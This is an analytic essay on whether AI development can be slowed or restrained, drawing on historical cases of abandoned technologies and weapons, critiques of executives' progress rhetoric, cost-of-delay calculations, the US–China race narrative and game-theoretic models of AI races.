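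Genetically modified (GM) crops are a better test because they were commercially successful. American farmers adopted them widely from the mid-1990s. Public opposition was strong in Europe, and the European Union approved no new GM products from 1998 to 2004. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. Approvals resumed, but in 2015 the EU let member countries ban GM cultivation, and many did. Since then European farmers have grown only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its livestock.

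The companies, plants and science were much the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so Europe's politics must explain much of the difference. Europe confined gene-spliced plants for nearly thirty years without trying to stop them elsewhere, and its farmers lost a tool that their competitors had. Berg and Singer complained as early as 1995 that regulators treated these plants more strictly than traditionally bred plants, which probably contain more unknown genetic changes. They blamed scientific illiteracy.

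Jeffrey Heninger investigated three such cases for AI Impacts. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, reflecting sunlight back into space might reduce global warming enough to be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year, at a cost of 1 to 10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented even the research. Some countries gave up nuclear power at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. In 2020 researchers did not deliberately infect volunteers to test covid vaccines, though doing so might have saved more than a month and many thousands of lives. One reason was that ethics boards are blamed when trials go wrong but get little credit when they go well.

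These estimates are rough, and AI Impacts is most unsure about who would have collected the gains. A vaccine company would not have kept most of the value of ending a pandemic early, and a country that cooled the planet would be paying for a benefit that other countries shared. The cases therefore show that societies can pass up enormous benefits, but they are weaker evidence about whether one company would give up enormous profits.

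### Weapons that states gave up and weapons they built

In 1995 a Chinese arms maker was already marketing a blinding laser, and the Red Cross was campaigning against such weapons because they would permanently blind soldiers. That October China, the United States and other powers agreed to a protocol that bans them from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. States may still use lasers to guide bombs and measure distances, even if these blind someone by accident. The protocol took effect in 1998, and no country is known to have made major use of a blinding laser since. Thierry takes this as proof that rivals can give up a weapon that works. Armies lost little, though, because they had other ways of putting soldiers out of action.

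Nuclear weapons offer a large military advantage, but few countries have them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. He was warning of what would happen if governments did nothing, so his figure was not simply a bad forecast. Most countries later signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, suppliers restricted exports, and the United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan and pressed others, including South Korea and Taiwan, to drop their programmes. Maas writes that states considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This is the strongest example against the idea that nobody can refuse a decisive military technology, although the countries that gave it up often relied on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally.

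Governments had much less success preventing the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. In October the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met under its chairman, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought a concerted effort would have a better than even chance of success within five years, but unanimously advised against one. Most members thought the country should never build the bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, and argued that the United States could probably detect a test if anyone broke the pledge.

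President Harry Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950, so its advice delayed the work by about three months. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some of the same physics in August 1953. Truman relied heavily on the belief that the Soviets could and would build a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Sakharov may well have been right, but his view was never tested because the United States never offered the pledge.

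An earlier American offer, the Baruch Plan of 1946, also failed. It proposed international control of atomic energy but let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the lesson that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. It also finds that the years just after the war were a rare period when powerful people seriously discussed giving up a monopoly.

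The ban on biological weapons failed in a different way, because the Soviet Union broke a treaty it had signed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet government helped to draft it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the programme had existed.

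The convention has no provisions for checking compliance, partly because a weapons laboratory is hard to tell from a medical one. Imperiale and Casadevall still count it a success, since 188 states have joined and there is no documented case of one state attacking another with biological weapons since it took effect. But the treaty was also meant to stop development, and for about two decades one of its main sponsors developed these weapons on a huge scale. Other governments could suspect this but not prove it.

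### What went with success

Maas lists three features that seem to have helped states or firms give up a technology on their own: a long development path with no profitable intermediate products, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. AI Impacts emphasises social norms and memorable accidents. Most of these factors, and what the cases above have in common, can be grouped into four conditions.

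| Case | Few producers | Visible activity | Low commercial value | Shared disgust or fear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Yes | Partly | Yes, for some years | Yes | Paused for seven months |
| Human cloning | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No credible birth |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | In battle | Yes | Yes | Use and transfer banned |
| Supersonic flight over US land | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, over noise | Banned since 1973 |
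| GM crops in Europe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Confined |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes, for bombs | Yes | Nine states |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | When tested | Yes | Among advisers | Built |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in public | Continued in secret |

The hydrogen bomb was built even though it meets the four conditions almost as well as blinding lasers do, so the conditions alone are not enough to stop a technology. Unlike with blinding lasers, leaders on both sides expected the bomb to bring a decisive advantage. This supports the view of Barnett and colleagues that prevention fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming military or economic edge, although they would need to explain why some states abandoned their nuclear programmes. The eight cases are too few, and were not chosen at random, so they cannot show how much each condition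 matters.

Frontier AI is somewhat easier to restrict because it has few producers. A few companies train the most capable models, and they depend on chips that very few factories can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments can track these chips largely because making them is so complex and centralised, but that governments would also have to block research into making untracked chips. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and rates AI's barriers to entry as low. That is true of running open-weight models but not of training frontier ones.

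AI development is only partly visible from outside. *The Closing Window* (2026) sketches a system that allows large clusters of chips only in monitored data centres, and buildings of that size are hard to hide. Their use is much less obvious, as AI Impacts points out, because a data centre training a new AI may look just like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant is easy to recognise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the problem with that of the Biological Weapons Convention and expects it to be harder still for military AI, because software is intangible and changes quickly. A secret programme on the Soviet model would be harder to run if it needed a giant data centre than if it needed only a copied file.

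Commercial incentives make AI much harder to stop than the nuclear-powered aircraft, because AI companies can sell each intermediate version. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control succeeds most often when military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not integrated into the rest of society. General-purpose AI meets neither condition well. Still, states can sometimes ban a military use of a technology and allow civilian ones. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons, while surgeons and engineers kept using lasers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* therefore goes too far in concluding that restricting military AI while allowing civilian AI is structurally impossible. *An anatomy of digital technology bans* finds that bans on digital technologies are also rarely complete.

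The fear of AI is real, but not everyone shares it. In the September 2026 dispute over slowing down AI, as in the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb, some of the people who understood the technology best were worried, while the person with the authority to stop it thought mainly about the rival. Unlike the scientists of 1949, today's executives have products to sell, so people have more reason to question their motives, whichever side they take.

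Partial success may also help less with AI than with earlier technologies. AI Impacts observes that two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If that is right, limiting such systems to nine countries, as nuclear weapons are limited today, would be a failure. But if the danger comes from many ordinary uses, such as surveillance or fraud, confining AI as Europe confined GM crops would help a good deal.

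Restricting a technology may also be harder once it is widely used. *AI is already here* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) argues that societies rarely settle the conditions for a technology before it becomes part of daily life, and cites a study of 130 technologies which found that newer, smaller and simpler ones generally spread faster. Biologists paused gene splicing a year after it first worked, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots. Thierry answers with the examples of leaded petrol and CFCs, the refrigerator gases that damage the ozone layer. Both were widely used when governments phased them out, and people kept their cars and fridges because manufacturers had found substitutes for the lead and the CFCs.

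## AI as the next step of progress

Someone who calls AI the next step of progress may mean that people will be able to do more than before, that they will live better, or that history moves in one direction, so that people can only go faster, slower or backwards. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Leaded petrol, which governments eventually phased out, made car engines run better but poisoned the people who breathed the exhaust, so it was progress in engineering but hardly in any wider sense.

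The claim about ability is the easiest to support. Our World in Data, a research website, begins its timeline of technology with stone tools 3.4 million years ago. Change was extremely slow for most of that time, but many people alive today have seen technologies become ordinary that they could not have imagined as children. However, such a short period of fast change gives little basis for predicting what comes next.

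Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made all three claims. He made the claim about ability in *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024, predicting that people would soon do "things that would have seemed like magic to our grandparents" (Altman, 2024). He moved from ability to welfare in an essay the next year, writing that "Scientific progress is the biggest driver of overall progress" (excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). He made the claim about direction in the 2024 essay, where he imagined a lamplighter of the past amazed by today's prosperity and expected people to find the prosperity of a hundred years from now just as amazing.

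Each step needs a further premise. Greater ability improves lives only if people mostly use it well and the benefits reach them. Past improvement points to future improvement only if its causes continue. Altman gives little argument for either premise, and readers may not notice because the same word, "progress", appears throughout. The Mauritius Times' critical commentary *The Intelligence Age* points out that not every change since the nineteenth century was for the better and that exponential growth can end.

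The idea that progress has a single direction also does the most to hide governance choices. If people assume the direction is fixed, they see only the speed as open to decision and don't ask what kind of AI to build or who should control it.

### Two executives' essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Altman's essay of about a thousand words with one of about ten thousand words that Amodei published a few weeks later. Barkett read both closely for what their wording takes for granted and leaves out, and found the same four rhetorical moves in each.

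One is to reject the role of prophet while making prophecies. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, says he is put off by AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts that AI could help to eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to 150 years within five to ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. Barkett thinks the disclaimer makes the predictions more credible. The contradiction is milder than Barkett suggests, because Amodei was objecting to companies that see themselves as shaping the world alone, and someone can make a bold forecast without claiming that role. Barkett's evidence from Altman is thin, since it consists of one sentence in which Altman admits that there will be serious challenges, without rejecting the role of prophet. In a passage quoted in Parekh's *AI*, Altman also wrote of superintelligence that he was "confident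 we'll get there".

Altman and Amodei also present the future they describe as the course history was already taking. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that the word "path" implies a destination that already exists. Altman sums up the research behind today's AI as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the investors and executives who chose to fund it. Amodei writes that AI will help humanity reach democracy and the rule of law sooner, since "this is where humanity was already headed".

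Here the texts are less fatalistic than Barkett's summary of them. Altman warned that if people build too little infrastructure, AI will be scarce, people will fight wars over it and mostly the rich will use it. So he thinks the outcome depends on a decision, although he recommends building more. Amodei's sentence begins "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Elsewhere in the essay he says that AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem inevitable "unless the risks derail everything", and that people's actions can greatly change the risks.

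The third move is to concede risks within an optimistic account. Altman admits that the story will not be entirely positive, but immediately adds that "the upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to work out how to handle the dangers. Barkett's reading fits Altman well, because nothing later in Altman's essay depends on the concession, but it fits Amodei badly. Barkett claims that Amodei ends by projecting liberal democracy as eternal, based on the phrase "eternal 1991", a reference to the end of the Cold War. But Amodei says only that a particular strategy "could optimistically lead to" such a world, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He also sees no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favour democracy. Amodei's essay does not contain the phrase "quasi-religious", which Barkett attributes to him, so Barkett's quotations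 need checking too.

Amodei's passage on "the opt-out problem" supports the charge better. He worries that the people least able to make good decisions will refuse technologies that would improve their decisions, and could become an underclass. He rules out coercion and hopes to increase their understanding of science. He seems to treat refusal mainly as a mistake to correct, but some people might understand a technology well and still not want it.

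Finally, both writers imply that their firms are indispensable. Amodei closes with "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real", where "we" could mean humanity or Anthropic. He also says that "powerful market forces" drive AI and worries about seeming to advertise his own business, contrary to Barkett's claim that neither essay mentions commercial dynamics. Still, he thinks democracies can stay ahead only through close cooperation between governments and private AI companies, which gives firms like his a central part.

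Barkett argues that two competitors with different cultures would not both write this way by choice alone, so their position must push them towards it. The evidence for this is weak because Barkett compares only two texts, both visions of a good future, and does not include a firm in a similar position that writes differently. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the likeness. A simpler explanation is that both firms need a lot of money. Barkett concedes that talk of inevitability may help to keep up a firm's valuation, but calls this explanation incomplete. Rehak notes that computer scientists introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to obtain research funds. Barkett also did not study readers, so the comparison cannot show whether such essays change anyone's decisions.

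### Four governments with one story

Governments use the same story. *Talking AI into Being* (Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, 2022) compares how the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany present AI and what future each government attaches to it. The plots are very similar. Officials recall a proud national history of science or industry, describe AI as an unavoidable upheaval, warn that other countries are moving ahead, and call for national leadership.

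The four governments agreed that AI was coming but disagreed about what it was for and who should be in charge. Chinese officials connected AI with national renewal and better government by the state, while American officials trusted private enterprise. The French stressed humanity and European independence, and the Germans wanted to preserve the strength of their manufacturers and spoke of the common good. These differences suggest that AI's arrival does not settle its purpose or who should control it.

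Bareis and Katzenbach go further and argue that money and official backing help bring these futures about. That is plausible, but they analysed documents and did not track what each country's spending achieved. Governments also write national strategies to rally support, which may explain some of the storyline they share. The United States has since replaced the policies they examined, and its 2025 Action Plan puts much more emphasis on a race.

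### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in technology companies, states the progress narrative with fewer qualifications than either executive. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) declares "We believe growth is progress" and claims that everything good follows from growth. Andreessen argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because population and natural resources can supply only a limited amount, and that more technology can solve any material problem. Defining growth as progress leaves no room to ask whether a particular kind of growth made people better off.

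Andreessen's evidence is a list of problems and the inventions that solved them, such as pandemics and vaccines, or darkness and electric light. These achievements are real, but they cannot show that technology solves every problem, and he leaves out inventions that caused problems. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* comments that nearly anyone can agree that progress is good without accepting the particular things Andreessen wants. The "enemies" he names include the precautionary principle (the rule that people should hold back from an activity until they know it is safe enough), "tech ethics" and "risk management".

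Andreessen is no determinist, however. He objects to slowing AI because he thinks it would be wrong, not because he thinks it would be impossible. He complains that America failed to build the 1,000 nuclear power plants President Nixon called for, which shows he thinks a society can refuse a technology. He wants people to accelerate technology deliberately, and he ends with a line from the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined".

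### What a year of delay costs

The strongest argument for developing AI quickly is that delay would let people die whom AI could have saved. Andreessen writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody stopped its development, a form of murder. Amodei gives a reason to think that many lives could be at stake. Biologists depend on a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and he believes that many more skilled researchers could make them ten times as fast. Scientists had known about the part of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR for some 25 years before anyone adapted it for gene editing. He guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

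The argument depends on several assumptions and is easiest to judge with numbers, which are only illustrative here. Suppose that a powerful AI system would help doctors prevent 10 million of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, and that building it a year later would delay all its cures by a year. The delay would then lead to 10 million more deaths. But if safety researchers use the extra year to reduce the probability of an AI disaster by *r*, and the disaster would kill *N* people, the delay saves *r* × *N* lives on average. If we count only lives, waiting is better when *r* × *N* is greater than 10 million.

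| Deaths in the disaster | Cut in risk needed if AI prevents 10 million deaths a year | Cut in risk needed if AI prevents 1 million deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone) | 0.125 percentage points | 0.0125 percentage points |
| 100 million | 10 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| 10 million | 100 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

Whether to delay AI depends mainly on how bad the worst outcome could be. If AI might kill everyone, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it only cuts the risk from 5 per cent to 4.8 per cent. If the worst plausible disaster would kill 10 million people, a year's delay would break even only if it cut the risk from 100 per cent to zero. Worries about fraud or biased decisions may justify restricting those uses, but not holding back a system that cures diseases.

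The case for delaying AI also depends on whether researchers can use the time to reduce the risk. If the first year of waiting cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point and each later year cuts it by half as much as the year before, the first four years save 80, 40, 20 and 10 million lives on average. Each year of delay also loses 10 million lives, so a fifth year would lose more than it saved. Even people who take the risk of extinction very seriously could therefore want a delay of three or four years and oppose a permanent halt.

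Andreessen's claim that any slowdown in AI leads to deaths amounts to setting *r* at zero. That would be correct if safety research needed the most advanced systems to make any progress, or if a more reckless developer caught up during the pause, in which case the risk might even rise. But if hasty deployment kills people, those deaths should count as much as the ones a cure would have prevented.

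Assuming that a year without the system means a year without its cures probably overstates the harm of delay. Researchers could keep using the AI they already have. Amodei stresses that experiments on cells, animals and people take time that no amount of intelligence can remove, so cures might have to wait for clinical trials whenever the AI arrived. He thinks regulators arguably should have approved the covid vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Changes to such rules could save lives at any level of AI. The system also might not work as hoped. If there is only an even chance that it delivers the cures, every figure in the table halves.

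People may also count lives differently. A patient with a year to live could reasonably accept a risk that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse. Anyone who cares about future generations has a further reason to avoid extinction, since it would prevent them from ever living. These disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts.

Under the first set of assumptions, the six-week delay that Amodei announced in November 2026 would lead to about 1.2 million deaths if it held up every cure by six weeks. It would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.014 percentage points to offset those deaths. Because other firms carry on, one firm's pause probably delays cures much less than that, but it probably also reduces the danger less.

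People who warn that delaying AI would cause deaths are assuming that society can choose to delay it, so their argument does not support the view that AI is inevitable.

### Who receives the gains

The calculation assumes that cures reach patients and that other gains reach the wider public. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that this happens only under certain conditions. They criticise the common belief that wages rise more or less automatically when technology makes an economy more productive.

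Their reasoning depends on the difference between average output per worker and what one more worker adds. Suppose 100 people in a workshop make 1,000 chairs a day, and the owner installs machines with which ten people make 1,500. Output per worker has risen from 10 chairs to 150, but an eleventh worker would have nothing to do, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to offer higher pay. If the owner instead buys better saws that let each worker, including any new one, make 15 chairs a day, hiring becomes more profitable. Even then, wages rise only if employers have to compete for workers, or if workers can bargain through a union or the law.

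Acemoglu and Johnson give many historical examples of who gained from new technology. Medieval mills and better farming raised output, but lords and the Church took much of the surplus and spent some of it on cathedrals. The cotton gin, a 1790s machine that separated cotton from its seeds, made the American South rich and led planters to extend slavery. British textile workers laboured long hours in the early factories, and their pay rose little for decades. Workers' conditions improved later in the nineteenth century, when new industries created new kinds of work and workers won the vote and the legal right to form unions. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that firms are now directing AI mainly towards replacing and monitoring workers, and they want governments to encourage tools that help workers instead. They also argue that the few people whose vision of technology prevails gain power from it.

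Economic historians disagree about how much British workers gained from industrialisation. Robert Allen estimated that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker grew by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Gregory Clark, using different price and wage records, found considerably larger gains for workers. War and rapid population growth also held wages down in those years, so machines may not be the only cause of the slow wage growth.

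Andreessen rejects this approach. He believes that markets set wages by what workers add, so technology raises wages by raising productivity, and he says 300 years of history prove it. Acemoglu and Johnson could accept that wages depend on what an additional worker adds, but they argue that a machine can raise total output without raising that amount. The record over three centuries favours Andreessen, since workers in rich countries are far better off than their ancestors were. But for Britain's early factory workers, a lag of several decades could last an entire working life.

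Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create. This is good evidence that most of the value goes to others, but it doesn't show how they divide it, say between factory owners and their employees, or who bears any harm.

A better objection to Acemoglu and Johnson is that people gain from technology in ways other than wages, as when a vaccine protects someone who is unemployed. Amodei notes that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa by ordinary trade and that doctors generally use new medicines. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. But that would take a huge effort by charities and governments, and he calls rapid economic growth in poor countries "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". He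 is closer to Acemoglu and Johnson on this than to Andreessen.

The other difficulty, a practical one, is that governments that want AI to help workers rather than replace them must predict which tools will help, and the same program may assist a senior lawyer and make a junior one unnecessary. Dafoe's warning about how hard it is to choose between technical paths also applies here. Governments can affect pay without making such predictions, for example through tax, schooling and union law.

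Altman expects the labour market to adjust. "We always find new jobs", he said on a podcast in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That has been true so far, partly because machines could do only some of the things that people do. Amodei expects people to stay employed for a while even when AI does 90 per cent of a job, since the remaining 10 per cent becomes more valuable. He thinks AI will eventually be so capable and cheap that this no longer holds, and that society will then need a different way to share out income.

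## AI as a race that must be won

People who describe AI as a race agree with those who describe it as progress that it is worth having, but add that a country must not wait for it because a rival will get it first. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in the Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

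People in American technology and defence began to worry in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", after the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

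The competition between the United States and China over AI only partly has the features of an ordinary race: at least two runners, a finish line they all know, and a prize the winner keeps.

### The finishing line

Under President Joe Biden, several senior officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whichever country had it first. They saw AGI as the finishing line and tried to keep China from reaching it by restricting its supply of advanced chips. Several of Trump's advisers reject this view. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack".

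These two finishing lines require nearly opposite policies. If AGI decides the race, American companies should keep their best chips out of China. If market share decides it, they should sell as many as they can. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own, and the government has since allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes such decisions as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

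Chinese officials describe a different goal. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), according to Transformer. Its drafters wanted to spread AI through many industries, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a versatile tool than a rival to the human mind.

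Writers for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, point out that military competition has no fixed endpoint either, and that armed forces keep accumulating dangerous AI capabilities.

### How long a lead lasts

The belief that the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage depends on a lead large enough for one power to dominate all the others. Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* identifies the possibility of such a lead as a hidden premise of the argument for racing, one that people should examine separately.

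Past leads have been short. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years. It also estimates that the best Chinese models are now about two to three months behind the best American ones, down from 12 to 14 months, even though the United States was tightening its chip controls during that time.

Such estimates depend on how people measure the gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index in late September 2026. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of every other open-weight model in the comparison it cited, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). A gap of about 12 points can't be converted directly into months, but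 it suggests that the American lead was still substantial. The next two open-weight models on Xiaomi's list were also Chinese. The gap between the two countries is therefore largely a gap between closed American models and Chinese models that anyone can download.

The Lawfare article argues that racing ahead also often speeds up the countries behind, because competitors copy a new model, reverse-engineer it or "distil" it, which means training a cheaper model on its answers. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of racing what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China, since China would then be catching up.

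Those who favor racing could argue that AI might soon start to improve itself, in which case a short lead could grow quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two researchers who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. That might matter a great deal in a war, though the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures a nuclear power would take to protect its weapons. Spies might also steal the leader's advances. The leader's advantage would last only if progress sped up greatly and the leader kept its methods secret.

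### Whether China is running

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They wrote that most of the influential policy advisers in China doubt AGI is near and think current methods are probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target and have concentrated on persuading firms to adopt AI, partly to make the economy less dependent on low-cost exports.

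Chinese spending also shows little sign of a race to AGI. Zhipu AI, one of the best-known Chinese developers, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power under its control, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state project to build AGI. Some of the country's leading scientists also doubt the American approach. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world.

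However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. If these shortages partly explain China's restraint, it could end when they do. Public documents also cannot rule out a secret programme, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, like Rendall and colleagues, limit their claim to the present.

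The sources for this view are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues cite him for the same conclusion. Transformer discloses that its main funder financed some of the organisations that, by its account, shaped Biden's China policy.

There is fairly good evidence that the Chinese government was not making an all-out dash for AGI in 2025 and early 2026, but this does not show that China had stayed out of the competition over AI. Beijing supports open models, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect it to keep doing so because the models bring influence and goodwill abroad. This resembles the contest Sacks describes, in which each country tries to get the world to use its technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race to AGI is taking place among American companies. A working paper from the Hoover Institution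 (2026), an American think tank, instead describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a few companies and one between the superpowers.

### A game between two governments

Even if neither government is racing yet, each may start because it expects the other to. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this fear is enough to start a race. Suppose two governments each decide whether to race or to restrain their AI programmes. If both restrain, each gets a result worth 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because both spend money on racing and neither gains much of a lead.

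Racing is then better whatever the rival does. It brings 4 instead of 3 against a rival that restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races. Both governments therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

These payoffs leave out the possibility that racing itself causes a disaster. Suppose that any racing, by one government or both, leads with probability *p* to a disaster worth −4 to each. A government that races alone then gets 4 with probability 1 − *p* and −4 with probability *p*, which averages 4 − 8*p*. This is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint once *p* exceeds one in eight. Above that, a government that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, so neither has a reason to break mutual restraint.

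But if both governments are already racing, neither has a reason to stop alone. Against a rival that races, a government gets 1 − 5*p* by racing and −4*p* by holding back, so racing is better unless disaster is certain. A government's choice therefore depends on the probability *q* it assigns to the other holding back, and restraint is better when *q* is greater than (1 − *p*) ÷ (7*p*).

| Chance that racing causes disaster | Payoff if both restrain | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff if both race | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
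|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 | None is enough |
| 20% | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 57% |
| 30% | 3 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 14% |

With these numbers, a government that sees a 20 per cent chance of disaster should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. People who agree on everything else in the game can still disagree about whether to race if they differ on how likely disaster is or how far to trust the rival.

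The two governments may also estimate the danger differently. If Washington puts the danger at 5 per cent, it races whatever Beijing does. Beijing might put it at 20 per cent, but once Washington is racing, Beijing does better by racing too, which gives it 0, than by holding back, which gives it −0.8. So the less worried government can draw the more worried one into a race.

The game assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If a government racing alone instead has time to be careful, and this halves the danger, racing alone remains attractive until *p* passes one in four. But holding back then halves the danger even if the rival keeps racing, so once *p* passes one in three, each government does better to hold back whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

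### Racing to the precipice

Governments and companies can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down.

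The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If it does not, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is slightly more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the point at which these effects balance, so that no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. When μ is 1 and the teams are fully hostile, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and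 80 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
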